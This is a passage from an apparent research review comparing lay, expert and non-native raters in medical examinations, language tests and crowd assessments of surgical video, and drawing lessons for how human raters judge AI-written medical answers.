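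Two groups can give equal scores on average and still disagree about many candidates. Suppose a physician passes 80 of 100 candidates, and an assessor fails ten of those 80 but passes ten of the 20 whom the physician failed. Both have passed 80 candidates, but they disagree about 20. Homer (2025), in *Going beyond hawks and doves*, argues that calling examiners severe or lenient can be too simple for a similar reason, and that examiners' combined patterns of scores and grades are a better guide to how poorly they agree.

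Chong and colleagues suggest that non-physicians may not know enough to give credit for certain questions, such as those that rule out another diagnosis. For example, a student might ask a patient with a swollen calf about recent long flights. A physician would recognise this as a check for a blood clot, while a non-physician might mistake it for small talk. Both examiners will tick "asks about recent travel" if it is on the checklist, but otherwise only the physician is likely to reward the question in a global rating.

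Humphrey-Murto and colleagues likewise concluded that trained assessors may be able to replace physicians in completing history-taking checklists, but their results did not support using trained assessors for global ratings. Other evidence suggests that people without medical degrees can record what a student did. Yousuf and Yousuf cite a study at five medical schools in which simulated patients did so with 94–96% accuracy. When they were wrong, they more often credited something the student had not done than missed something the student had done.

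Global ratings are also prone to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. An examiner who cannot judge the medicine has less evidence to weigh against a student's pleasant manner.

### Lay crowds and surgical video

Lay judges might seem better suited to assessing surgical skill, because much of it is visible. *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier studies in which crowds consistently picked out the best and worst performers. Those studies used basic exercises, such as moving pegs with keyhole instruments, and the novices were far less skilled than the experts.

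Olsen and colleagues set a harder test, asking 149 Danish volunteers, with a median age of 65, and two experienced surgeons to rate five-minute clips of simulated robotic operations to remove the prostate. Fifteen surgeons had each performed three parts of the operation. Five were novices, five had experience of other robotic operations and five were experienced in this one. The two expert raters' scores separated the novices from the experienced surgeons, though not from the middle group. The volunteers' scores separated novices from experienced surgeons on only one of the three parts. In 49% of their ratings of novices and 52% of their ratings of experienced surgeons, the volunteers said they would trust the doctor to operate on them.

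The comparison was a little unfair to the volunteers. The researchers tested the volunteers' scores separately for each part of the operation because those scores were unstable, but they tested the experts' scores for all three parts combined. The volunteers' averages add up to 47.5 for the novices, 48.3 for the middle group and 51.7 for the experienced surgeons. This is the right order, so the volunteers may have detected small differences in skill. General familiarity with health care did not help. Twenty-five volunteers had trained for health care jobs, mostly as care workers or nurses, and their scores were slightly further from the experts' than the other volunteers' scores were.

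Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, used video of eight real operations for oesophageal cancer, cut into 64 clips. Paid online workers and nine specialist surgeons scored the clips for depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency and handling of tissue, for a total between 4 and 20. The online workers produced 1,984 clip ratings in under two days, while the surgeons took three and a half months to rate 128 clips and 16 full-length videos.

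Both groups' scores averaged 14.34, but the experts' scores for individual clips ranged from 7.5 to 19.5 and the crowd's only from 12.84 to 15.63. Averaging explains some of the crowd's narrower range, since each crowd score came from about 31 people and each expert score from only two. If averaging were the only cause, though, the small differences left in the crowd's scores should have followed the experts' fairly closely. They hardly did, with an ICC of 0.18 between the two groups' clip scores.

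The experts also rated the full-length videos with a detailed tool designed for this operation. Their clip scores correlated with these ratings at 0.76, and the crowd's at 0.19. The same experts scored both the clips and the full videos, which probably raised their correlation, and both figures are very uncertain because there were only eight operations. Blood loss, which does not depend on the experts' opinions, was lower in operations whose clips they rated higher (a correlation of −0.81). The crowd's correlation with blood loss was −0.39 and not significant. Neither group's scores were related to the surgical team's experience.

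Lay crowds seem to judge well when a poor performance looks clumsy to anybody. But in a cancer operation, a surgeon can work smoothly while cutting in the wrong place. Viewers who don't know the anatomy will miss that, even if there are 30 of them.

### The Occupational English Test

Raters for the Occupational English Test (OET), by contrast, are experts in language and not in medicine. Health professionals who trained abroad take the test to show that their English is good enough for clinical work in Australia and some other countries. In the speaking test, the candidate plays the clinician in two role plays of about five minutes, with someone else as the patient or a relative. Raters trained as language teachers then score the audio recordings. Australian law requires separate assessments of language and professional competence, so these raters are not supposed to judge the medicine.

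*The judgements of language-trained raters and doctors in a test of English* (Lumley, 1995) compared the two groups after complaints that doctors were passing a test of English but falling short at work. Ten language-trained raters and ten doctors scored 20 recordings of role plays, and their judgements were broadly similar. The doctors were slightly more lenient, but the groups' averages did not differ significantly. Lumley concluded that the test could justifiably rely on language-trained raters.

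Pill and McNamara (2016) point out in *How much is enough?* that the doctors were asked for only one score, for overall communicative effectiveness, on the language raters' own six-point scale. The agreement therefore showed that doctors could apply the language raters' criterion as the raters did, but not whether the doctors thought a candidate was ready to work with patients.

Later researchers started from what clinicians notice. In *Drawing on indigenous criteria for more authentic assessment*, Pill (2016) collected comments from medical and nursing educators who watched videos of trainees with patients, along with 46 written reports on trainee family doctors. The educators paid much less attention to language than to clinical knowledge and its use. One criticised a trainee for not offering counselling before an HIV test. Another complained that a trainee had asked about sexually transmitted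 disease "almost out of the blue".

A language teacher can learn to notice the abrupt question but has no basis for judging the missing counselling. Pill therefore left clinical skills out of the new criteria, as the law also required. Pill also left out body language because the raters hear only audio. The remaining comments became a checklist of 24 indicators and two scoring criteria. "Clinician Engagement" covers the candidate's manner and awareness of the patient's concerns, and "Management of Interaction" covers how the candidate gathers and gives information.

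O'Hagan, Pill and Zhang (2016), in *Extending the scope of speaking assessment criteria in a specific-purpose language test*, trained seven of the test's raters to use these criteria at a one-day workshop. The raters then scored 300 role plays by 150 candidates, with two raters for each. They applied the criteria consistently and felt fairly confident about them. Their scores on the new criteria correlated at 0.82 with their scores on four existing language criteria. Random error lowers such a correlation, so the researchers corrected it using the reliability of each set of scores, 0.81 for the new criteria and 0.93 for the existing ones:

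$$\frac{0.82}{\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.93}} \approx 0.94$$

The new criteria ranked candidates much as the old ones did, though further tests suggested that the new criteria also measured something the old ones did not. The rankings may be similar because people who speak English well communicate better with patients. The raters may also have let their opinion of a candidate's English influence the new scores. The researchers tried to limit this halo effect by giving the two sets of criteria scales of different lengths. O'Hagan and colleagues could not tell whether the raters had learned to notice what clinicians value or had only learned to use the criteria reliably.

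Pill and McNamara compared the two professions more directly. They asked clinicians to judge recordings as if they were the candidate's supervisor, but to ignore clinical knowledge. They then compared the clinicians' ranking with a ranking based on the language raters' scores under the new criteria. They counted the rankings of a recording as clearly different if the clinicians placed it among recordings at least two grades away from the grade the language raters gave it. They also used the clinicians' judgements to set new grade boundaries, and regraded 30 candidates from each profession.

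| Profession | Clinicians | Recordings | Clearly differently ranked | Passes out of 30, old system | Passes out of 30, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 13 | 26 | 4 (15%) | 20 | 16 |
| Nursing | 18 | 25 | 6 (24%) | 15 | 13 |
| Physiotherapy | 8 | 24 | 3 (13%) | 23 | 23 |

The two groups agreed on most recordings, but the new system changed who passed. It was stricter at the pass mark for doctors and nurses, but also gave more top grades (eight instead of three in medicine). The criteria and the grade boundaries changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Lumley's doctors had been slightly more lenient than the language raters, whereas the later clinicians may have been stricter partly because they were judging readiness for work. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves, and the 13 doctors' ratings of one recording fell into five of the seven categories.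 It is unclear how far any of the clinicians managed to ignore clinical knowledge.

The criteria were harder to transfer in the writing test, in which candidates write a referral letter. Health professionals interviewed for *Towards improved language assessment of written health professional communication* (Knoch, McNamara and colleagues, 2015) wanted concise letters that gave the patient's background, current condition and relevant results, and explained what the reader should do next. But a rater needs some medical knowledge to tell which results are relevant.

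In *'I will go to my grave fighting for grammar'*, Knoch, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 15 language-trained raters score letters against a new, professionally relevant scale. The scores were generally satisfactory by statistical standards, but some raters said they lacked the medical knowledge to apply the scale confidently. Their doubts deserve some weight, because raters can score a letter consistently without knowing that it omits a test result the next doctor needs.

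### From clinical performance to AI answers

A checklist supplies part of the knowledge that a rater lacks. The expert who wrote it has already decided what matters, so the rater only has to see whether it happened. How well this works depends on the item. One item on the OET checklist concerns compound questions, in which the clinician asks several things at once without waiting for a reply. Any attentive listener can learn to spot those. Another item credits the candidate for predicting what might be unexpected for the patient and preparing them for it. The rater can't judge that without knowing what is likely to happen to the patient.

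To reach an overall judgement, a rater must also decide how much each point matters. At the OET workshop, the trainers warned that more ticks on the checklist would not necessarily mean a higher score, and two of the seven raters had trouble reconciling their ticks with their scores. The warning was sensible because one dangerous mistake can outweigh ten courteous phrases, but a rater can't work out from the ticks alone which mistake is dangerous.

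Choosing the better of two AI answers is closer to giving a global rating than to filling in a checklist. A rubric could help lay raters as a checklist does. If it included "recommends a first blood test within days", a lay rater could mark down the two-week advice that otherwise looks reasonable. But one OSCE checklist can serve hundreds of students because they all perform the same task. Chatbot users ask widely varying questions, so an expert has to write new items for each one or settle for general items that give the rater less knowledge.

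AI answers are in some respects easier to judge than a student's clinical performance. A rater can reread an answer and look up a drug, while an OSCE examiner usually sees a short encounter once. Written text also has no accent or nervous manner to influence the rater. But a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so the rater may not get the useful sign of uncertainty that a student's hesitation can give.

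Exam candidates may also differ from each other more than two AI answers do, which makes it easier for examiners to agree on how to rank them. The trainees in Karachi had one to five years of clinical experience, and each completed six stations. Preference data often consist of single choices between two answers of similar quality. A lay rater who could rank those trainees almost as a specialist did might still do little better than chance when two well-written answers differ only in a dose.

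## How a rater's first language and fluency affect judgement

A rater who knows the correct dose of a drug can still approve a wrong dose by misreading the sentence. Misreading is presumably more common in a second language, but non-native raters might also differ from native ones in other ways. Researchers have tested several of these possible differences, almost always outside AI.

| Possible effect | Evidence so far |
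|---|---|
| Missing a hedge, such as "may" or "probably" | Tests of students and researchers reading academic English |
| Misreading a negation or a dose instruction | No direct test on raters |
| Reading more slowly and retaining less | A survey of scientists and a randomised trial with physicians |
| Judging a medical harm as less serious | A randomised experiment with Mandarin speakers |
| Giving different weight to grammar and content | A comparison of language teachers |
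| Favouring a familiar accent or dialect | Studies of accents in speaking tests |
| Applying another country's medical norms | No study that separates this from language |

Medical norms depend on where a doctor trained and worked, not on language. But place and language often go together, so anyone comparing raters from different countries can easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

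### Reading in a second language

A rater who doesn't register the "may" in "this rash may be an allergic reaction" will treat that cautious answer as equivalent to the overconfident "this rash is an allergic reaction". Đorđević, Vesić Pavlović and Pavlović (2026), in *Learners' Awareness of Hedges and Boosters in Academic Discourse*, gave 91 agriculture students in Belgrade 15 English sentences and asked whether the writer presented each claim as certain, probable or possible. The students recognised certainty better than probability or possibility, and those with better English did better overall. The master's students had taken lessons on hedging but did not score significantly higher than the bachelor's students, who had not.

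Đorđević and colleagues cite a small 1996 study in which Low found that native English speakers, too, were largely unaware of hedges. Since the Belgrade study had no native speakers for comparison, it can't show how much of the students' difficulty came from reading in a second language. The link with proficiency is better evidence that language matters, although the students with the best English may also have been the strongest students in general.

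Some readers notice a hedge and dislike it. In *Hedging*, Alonso Alonso, Alonso Alonso and Torrado Mariñas (2012) showed 30 researchers at a Spanish university two versions of an English passage, one hedged and one not, and asked which was more academic. Only 16 chose the hedged version. When asked to underline the words that made another passage academic, the researchers often passed over the hedges. Alonso Alonso and colleagues concluded that Spanish readers often fail to identify hedges or regard them as evasive. The task was indirect, because someone can understand "might" without thinking that it makes a text academic. The study also had no native English speakers for comparison. But if some raters find hedging evasive, they will tend to choose the more confident of two answers, even when the evidence is weak.

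Negations and dose instructions could cause more serious mistakes. "Do not stop the tablets unless your doctor tells you to" is easy to misread as its opposite, and "every day" is easy to confuse with "every other day". The nearest evidence concerns the general public. UCSF's *Lack of English Proficiency Undermines Patient Care* (2005) describes a study in which limited English was a barrier to understanding medical information and raised the risk of adverse reactions to medication. People whose job is to rate English text probably read it better than many of those respondents. Nobody seems to have counted how often raters misread a dose.

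There is more direct evidence on reading speed. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* surveyed scientists about the extra work that English demands of them. Among those who had published just one paper in English, non-native speakers from countries with moderate English proficiency took a median of 46.6% longer than native speakers to read a paper in English, and those from low-proficiency countries took 90.8% longer. The non-native speakers were not slow readers in general, since they read papers in their own language faster than native English speakers read papers in English. At those rates, a batch of answers that takes a native rater ten minutes would take about 15 minutes for a rater from the moderate-proficiency group and 19 for one from the low-proficiency group. If the developer sets a time limit or pays by the task, the slower readers have a reason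 to skim.

Subject knowledge does not fully make up for the difficulty of reading in a second language. In *Paper or screen, mother tongue or English*, Gulbrandsen, Schroeder and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 114 Scandinavian family physicians to read a medical review article in English or in their mother tongue. The physicians had ten minutes to read it and were then asked about 13 key facts. The median score was 4 for those who read in their mother tongue and 3 for those who read in English. The loss was small, and the trial tested memory, whereas a rater can usually go back to the text. Still, comparing two long answers requires some memory.

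Reading in a second language can also change how bad a harm seems, even to someone who understands the language. In *Using a Foreign Language Changes Medical Judgments of Preventative Care* (Hayakawa, Pan and Marian, 2021), 160 native Mandarin speakers who had studied at US universities read ten medical scenarios, either all in Mandarin or all in English. One described the symptoms of flu and the possible side effects of a flu shot. Participants rated how bad such harms were on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 71.81 in Mandarin and 60.51 in English. That gap is nearly one standard deviation of the participants' average ratings.

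Poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the gap, because the gap did not vary with participants' self-rated spoken English. Hayakawa and colleagues had predicted the gap from earlier evidence that people react less emotionally in a second language. The translation may have contributed if the Mandarin descriptions sounded slightly worse, though the researchers had checked them by translating them back into English. The English readers took more account of the stated percentages when estimating their own risk, so their judgement was not simply worse.

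If the effect carries over to AI ratings, raters reading in a second language would give a dangerous answer a lower harm score than native readers would. Their preferences between two answers are harder to predict. When both answers carry similar risks, a rater may discount the risks equally and choose the same answer they would have chosen in their first language. When only one is dangerous, discounting the danger could make the rater more willing to choose that answer for its clarity or warmth.

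### Native and non-native raters in language tests

International English examinations employ both native and non-native English speakers as raters, so language testers have often compared the two groups. These comparisons vary the raters' first language rather than their profession, which the studies of the Occupational English Test varied.

Kim (2005), in *An investigation into variability of tasks and teacher-judges*, had 12 Canadian and 12 Korean teachers of English score students' spoken English without written criteria. In 1,727 ratings, the two groups differed little in severity or consistency. But the teachers' 3,295 written comments showed that the groups relied on different features of a performance. The groups also used the steps of the scale differently.

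Two equally severe groups can therefore prefer different answers, for example if one attends more to wording and the other to content. But Kim's teachers had to choose their own criteria, and a shared rubric might have brought the groups closer.

In the best-known study on writing, *The influence of rater language background on writing performance assessment*, Johnson and Lim (2009) analysed scores for compositions in a Michigan English test to see whether raters favoured or penalised any of 21 language groups of candidates. The results were reassuring, as every rater showed minimal bias, with no pattern related to language. But only four of the raters were non-native speakers (two had Spanish as their first language, one had Korean, and one was bilingual in Filipino and Chinese). The analysis also adjusted for each rater's general severity first, so it tested for favouritism towards particular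 groups and not for overall strictness.

Familiarity with an accent seems to affect scores. In *The Relationship Between Raters' Prior Language Study and the Evaluation...*, Winke, Gass and Myford (2011) trained 107 raters for four hours. The raters then scored recordings drawn from 432 samples by 72 speakers of Chinese, Korean or Spanish who had taken the TOEFL, a widely used test of English. Raters who had learned Spanish as a second language were significantly more lenient towards Spanish speakers, as were those who had learned Chinese as a second language towards Chinese speakers. A rater therefore doesn't need to share a speaker's first language to favour that speaker.

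Bogorevich's smaller study, *Native and Non-Native Raters of L2 Speaking Performance*, directly tested the effect of a shared first language. It compared how 23 North American and 23 Russian teachers of English scored 75 recordings by Arabic, Chinese and Russian speakers, using a TOEFL rubric. The two groups did not differ significantly in average severity, which was 0.12 on the Rasch scale for the North Americans and −0.12 for the Russians. Severity varied much more among individual teachers within each group, with standard deviations of 0.55 and 0.78.

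For the Russian speakers alone, the gap widened to 0.54, with the Russian teachers more lenient. A Russian teacher would choose the higher of two adjacent scores about 63% of the time when a North American would choose it half the time. The p-value was 0.036, which is weak evidence when there were three language groups to test. Bogorevich also did not test whether the gap for Russian speakers was significantly larger than the gaps for the other two groups, which were 0.14 and 0.12.

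Earlier results conflict even more. Bogorevich lists several studies in which non-native raters were stricter, one in which native raters were stricter, and others that found no difference. The studies varied in whether raters judged speech or writing, and in whether they had training or a rubric or had never scored anything before. Training and rubrics push raters towards a common standard, so a finding of minimal bias in an established examination does not rule out larger differences among untrained raters.

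Native speakers from different countries also differ in how strictly they rate. Chalhoub-Deville and Wigglesworth, cited by Bogorevich, compared raters from four English-speaking countries and found that Americans were the most lenient and Britons the strictest. The same Korean teachers could therefore seem strict or lenient depending on whether they are compared with Americans or Britons.

These results apply only partly to AI answers, because the raters were judging how well learners used English, and an AI answer is usually grammatical and has no accent. For preference data, the differences in criteria that Kim found could matter more than differences in how harshly raters score, but an English teacher's criteria for a student's speech are a poor guide to what a physician would notice in advice about a drug.

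### Language learners as annotators

In *Rethinking Annotation*, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to AI work, the labelling of text to train language models. They recruited 36 people who were learning English, Korean or Indonesian, at basic, intermediate or advanced level. The four kinds of task were judging whether a text was positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, marking names of people and places, and finding the answer to a question in a given paragraph. One group of learners could use dictionaries and the other saw machine translations.

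| Annotators | Correct out of 10 | Agreement | Minutes per 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 8.53 | 0.77 | 4.07 |
| Learners with dictionaries | 7.72 | 0.70 | 6.92 |
| Learners with machine translation | 7.31 | 0.67 | 6.49 |

Unlike kappa, the agreement score doesn't correct for chance. Intermediate and advanced learners were about equally accurate whatever the difficulty, while beginners tended to fail on complex questions. Learners did better with dictionaries than with translations, perhaps partly because the learners of Indonesian saw translations into English, which they may not have read fluently. Every learner had one of these aids, so the experiment can't show how much either helped compared with having no aid.

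Majority voting removed most of the learners' disadvantage. With voting, native speakers got 19 of 120 questions wrong, and learners got 21.5 wrong on average. Much of the learners' extra error must therefore have been random. Some of the remaining mistakes came from unreliable reference labels or ambiguous questions.

Yoo and colleagues also trained language models on artificial labels, which they generated to match how often learners gave each label because they had too few real ones. These models reached about 94% of the performance of models trained on the reference labels. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the artificial labels would not preserve systematic errors, such as many learners failing on the same difficult sentences.

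The experiment is a good argument against rejecting non-native annotators automatically, especially as many raters read English far better than an intermediate learner does. But its tasks needed little specialist knowledge, and Yoo and colleagues warn that results may differ on tasks that require more background knowledge. A dictionary also helps only when readers realise that they don't know a word, so it wouldn't help someone who skips over "unless".

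### Raters' countries in studies of medical AI

Studies of medical AI often report where the raters live, which is a poor substitute for knowing their first language or fluency. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, tested Google's Med-PaLM 2. Of the 15 physician raters, six were in the US, four in the UK and five in India. All six lay raters lived in India.

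If the physicians and lay raters had disagreed, it would have been unclear whether medical training or location was responsible. The two groups also judged different things, as they had in the Med-PaLM study. Living in India does not show that a rater is not fluent in English, and Singhal and colleagues did not report any rater's first language.

The physicians' agreement suggests that those in the three countries did not apply very different standards. Three raters drawn at random from the pool scored each answer to one set of 140 questions, and kappa was above 0.8 on ten of 12 criteria. But there was no such check on the direct comparisons, in which physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to other physicians' answers on eight of nine criteria. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how these preferences related to the raters' experience or expectations.

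A more recent survey, *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026), compared physicians by region and experience level. Each of the 52 physicians ranked three answers to each of three patient questions from Reddit. GPT-4.0 wrote one answer, Meta AI another and a verified physician the third. On average, GPT-4.0's answers ranked 1.63, Meta AI's 1.83 and the physicians' 2.53, where 1 is best.

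The preference for AI answers appeared in every region, but the regional samples were tiny. GPT-4.0's average rank was 1.55 among 25 respondents from North America, 1.59 among 13 from Africa and 1.91 among eight from Asia. The gap between North America and Asia would be only borderline significant even if the rankings were independent, which they weren't because each physician gave several. The physicians also saw randomly chosen questions, so the regional groups may have judged different answers. Brooks and colleagues ran no formal tests and call the differences descriptive.

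Europe and the "Americas" category had one respondent each. The abstract gives Meta AI an average rank of 1.33 in Europe and 1.75 in the Americas, but the main text gives 1.67 for both. One person ranking answers to three questions cannot produce an average of 1.75. The survey also collected no information about language, and region is a poor proxy for language because a physician in Nigeria, for example, may have studied medicine entirely in English.

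### Separating language from expertise

No published study appears to have asked native and non-native raters to judge the same specialist AI answers. Even researchers who study annotators closely tend to recruit mainly one group. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had 21 annotators judge whether a statement followed from a caption or a photograph. Most were non-native English speakers with high self-reported proficiency, and the researchers left a comparison with native speakers to future work. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) recruited native speakers from the relevant regions to rate 6,423 pairs of AI answers in 47 language varieties. Giving some of those pairs to fluent non-native raters would be a cheap way to measure the effect of language, but it would not show whether medical knowledge changes that effect.

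To separate the effects of medical expertise and first language, researchers would need native and non-native speakers among both physicians and lay raters, all judging the same medical answers. Some answers would contain errors that specialists had planted and checked, such as a wrong dose, a reversed negation, a missing warning or a guess stated as fact. Others would be sound, so that a group could not do well by flagging everything.

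Suppose the groups detected these shares of the planted errors (the numbers are invented):

| | Native | Non-native |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 80% | 70% |
| Lay raters | 30% | 25% |

Reading in a second language would cost the physicians 10 percentage points and the lay raters 5. The difference between those costs is the interaction:

$$(80 - 70) - (30 - 25) = 5$$

A positive interaction would mean that physicians lose more than lay raters, perhaps because lay raters would have missed most of the errors in any language. A negative interaction would suggest that medical knowledge helps people recover from misreading, as when a physician rereads a sentence because the dose looks impossible. For hiring, the comparison between non-native physicians and native lay raters matters most. With these numbers, the physicians would be far better, but the lay raters might be better at catching a reversed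 negation.

Researchers should measure fluency with a reading test instead of inferring it from a rater's passport or address. They should also recruit native and non-native physicians who trained in the same country, so that different medical norms do not look like an effect of language. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, a study would need about 290 independent judgements in each group. The real number would be higher because judgements by the same rater tend to resemble each other, and estimating the interaction would require still more.

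Non-native raters could also judge half the answers in English and half in their first language, with the halves swapped between raters. Comparing each rater's scores in the two languages would remove differences in training and general strictness, provided the translators preserved every planted error. Running the test with and without a time limit would show how much of any remaining gap disappears when raters can read at their own pace.

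## How the language of an answer affects its score

The accuracy of an answer about a drug may not match the quality of its writing. To measure how much the wording affects the score, researchers keep the content as constant as they can, change the language or accent, and check whether similar raters score it differently.

### Why good writing suggests good content

Among human authors, good writing is some evidence of knowledge. Tzortziou Brown, Haviland and colleagues (2025), in *Language of primary medical qualification and differential MRCGP exam attainment*, compared doctors' results in the British general practice examination with their earlier scores on IELTS, a test of English. Among doctors who had qualified abroad, those with higher reading and writing scores tended to do better on the examination's computer-based knowledge test. This may be partly because the knowledge test is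 in English. Still, a reader who knows nothing else about two doctors could reasonably guess that the better writer knows a little more.

Guessing from fluent writing that an answer is accurate is much riskier with a language model than with a person, because a model can write fluently whether or not it has the facts right. In Krichevsky and colleagues' Hannover comparison of drug advice, the least experienced of the three evaluators found false information in nearly half of the chatbot's answers, yet gave its answers overall a median score of 4 for quality of language, compared with 5 for the physicians' answers.

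Raters are sometimes right to mark an answer down for its language. Peters, in *The Philosophical Debate on Linguistic Bias*, reserves "bias" for cases where the language should be irrelevant to the judgement. If the wording leaves a patient unsure how many tablets to take, the answer is worse and the rater should mark it down. The rater is biased if the meaning is clear but they still judge the advice less accurate because of its wording. Peters describes two possible causes. An accent or turn of phrase may bring a stereotype to mind, or unfamiliar language may take more effort to process and leave the reader with a worse impression. Raters who know that an AI wrote the answer have no foreign author to stereotype, so the extra effort is probably the more relevant cause.

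### False facts against bad grammar

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how raters weigh factual errors against language errors. They took 40 questions that needed no specialist knowledge and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer. Some versions contained false statements, others imitated the mistakes of someone learning English, and half were about 50 words long instead of 100. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited them where necessary.

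Raters then chose the better of two versions or called a tie. The crowdworkers were 377 people in the US with strong records on Amazon's task marketplace. The "experts" were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were not experts in the subjects of the questions. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

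$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings, and $E_A$ is the expected share of wins for A, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, with spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, with grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, half the length | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, good English | 1025 | 892 |

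The formula predicts that crowdworkers would prefer a fluent answer full of major errors to a correct one with bad grammar 51% of the time, while experts would prefer it only 22% of the time. It also predicts that crowdworkers would prefer the fluent false answer to a short correct one 58% of the time.

Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the crowdworkers' choices, because some of the false statements were absurd, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress. Many crowdworkers may not have read closely, which would also explain why their ratings for all 12 versions stayed near the starting value of 1000. The experts' ratings are rough because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4 wrote each version separately, so a "learner" answer could differ from the standard one in its advice as well as its grammar.

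### The same clinical performance with and without an accent

Kozato, Patel and Shikino (2020), in *A randomised controlled pilot trial of the influence of non-native English accents*, tested whether a non-native English accent affects marks in an OSCE. They filmed a professional actor playing a medical student who asks a patient about leg pain, with and without an Indian accent. They used two scripts with the same content in a different order, so that examiners would be less likely to guess the study's purpose. Each examiner watched one script with the accent and the other without it, then completed a 21-item checklist and gave a global grade.

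Of 42 British examiners recruited, 32 finished. The checklist total, which could range from 21 to 63, averaged 41.6 both with and without the accent. The global grades were also close. The accented performances received five fails and no "good" grades, while the unaccented ones received four fails and one "good". Twenty examiners gave both performances the same grade, seven graded the unaccented one higher and four graded it lower.

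The trial was too small to rule out a bias large enough to matter. Kozato and colleagues calculated that they needed 148 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect. The published averages and spreads are compatible with a true gap of nearly three checklist points in either direction. They conclude that the examiners were not biased, but they also call the trial a pilot and say they could not exclude bias in the global grades. They did not ask about the examiners' first languages, and they used only one actor and one accent.

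Another problem is that every examiner watched the accented performance first. If examiners tend to mark a second performance more strictly, the order could have hidden a penalty for the accent. If they tend to mark it more generously, the order could have created the slight difference in global grades.

Research on accents outside medicine is also inconsistent. Peters describes an experiment by Lev-Ari and Keysar in which listeners judged trivia statements less likely to be true when the speaker had a foreign accent. Souza and Markman failed to reproduce this result in three experiments using the same method. In another study, listeners interpreted implausible sentences more charitably when the speaker had a foreign accent, apparently because they expected slips of the tongue. A similarly charitable rater might dismiss a wrong dose as a typo.

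### The same research in standard and non-standard English

A trial that used written text is closer to the rating of AI outputs. In Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, scholars rated the scientific quality of four research abstracts on a five-point scale. Each abstract had a standard and a non-standard English version. To make the non-standard versions, one person translated the abstracts into Chinese and another translated them back. The researchers then corrected any changes to the science but left the unconventional language. For example, "development of tone" became "development of the tone".

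The non-standard versions received lower ratings. In the preregistered analysis, their odds of being rated above any given point on the scale were about a quarter of those for standard English. But the p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold, and the estimate is extremely imprecise, as the results are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a 14-fold difference in the odds.

Much of the planned data was also missing. Of the 102 people who responded, 37 rated all four abstracts, 16 rated some and 43 rated none, while the other six saw a faulty version of the survey. Because of a separate mistake, half of the participants saw only standard English, so just two abstracts appeared in both standard and non-standard English. When the researchers compared only those two abstracts, the difference was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.209). Only one of the two clearly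 did worse in non-standard English.

Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call their results "statistically inconclusive". They also did not check whether readers understood both versions equally well, so some of the lower ratings could reflect confusion rather than bias. Peters adds that the people who stayed to the end may not represent reviewers in general. The researchers say they made the English worse than that of most non-native scholars they had read, so an ordinary non-native author might face a smaller penalty or none.

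The trial gives some reason to suspect that language affects judgements of scientific quality, but it can't show how large the effect is. Peters found no other experiment on the question. How reliably reviewers judge research is a separate problem.

### Using paired examiners to test for bias

Trials need staged performances or specially written texts, but an examination board that pairs its examiners can also look for bias in ordinary marks. The British physicians' examination pairs its examiners, and McManus, Elder and Dacre (2013), in *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, used its marks to look for bias related to ethnicity and sex, rather than language, in more than 2,000 of them.

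For each mark, they subtracted the examiner's score, $m_i$, from the score that the co-examiner gave the same performance, $s_i$:

$$d_i = s_i - m_i$$

A severe examiner has a positive average $d$ for every group of candidates, whereas a biased examiner's average $d$ differs between groups. Suppose an examiner marks white candidates 0.2 points below the co-examiners and non-white candidates 0.6 points below. The 0.2 is general severity, and the extra 0.4 is a possible sign of bias, since both examiners saw the same performances. Each examiner had worked with many colleagues, 21 on average in the older form of the examination, so one unusual partner would have had little influence.

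The researchers checked the method by comparing candidates with odd and even examination numbers, a difference that should not affect marks. The method flagged about 6% of examiners, close to the 5% expected by chance. After correcting for the large number of tests, they found no examiner with significant sex bias. Only one examiner, who was non-white, showed signs of ethnic bias in both the old and new forms of the examination, giving relatively higher marks to non-white candidates.

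This strict correction may have caused the method to miss weaker biases. Without it, the method flagged 9.6% of examiners for possible ethnic bias in the older examination, about equally in each direction. Like other comparisons between raters, the method can't detect a bias that all the raters share. Comparing pairs of people who rate AI outputs could reveal that one of them is unusually impressed by polished writing, but not that the whole pool is too impressed by it.

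McManus and colleagues also showed that having only one examiner's marks can make a fair examiner look biased. They discarded half of each pair's marks and compared the scores that each remaining examiner had given to white and non-white candidates. A very large number of examiners seemed to favour white candidates. But the non-white candidates, many of whom had trained abroad, scored lower on average, so even an examiner who marked everyone fairly would have given them lower marks. Comparing each examiner's marks with the same candidates' marks at other stations did not solve the problem.

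### Why a gap between language groups is not proof of bias

The British general practice examination has a similar gap between doctors from different language backgrounds. Tzortziou Brown and colleagues analysed the first attempts of the 28,020 candidates who sat it between 2013 and 2021. The knowledge test is computer-based, so no examiner hears the candidate speak. In the clinical skills assessment, an OSCE that ran until 2020, examiners watched candidates consult with patients.

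| Where and how the doctor trained | Passed both parts | Odds of passing the knowledge test | Odds of passing the clinical skills assessment |
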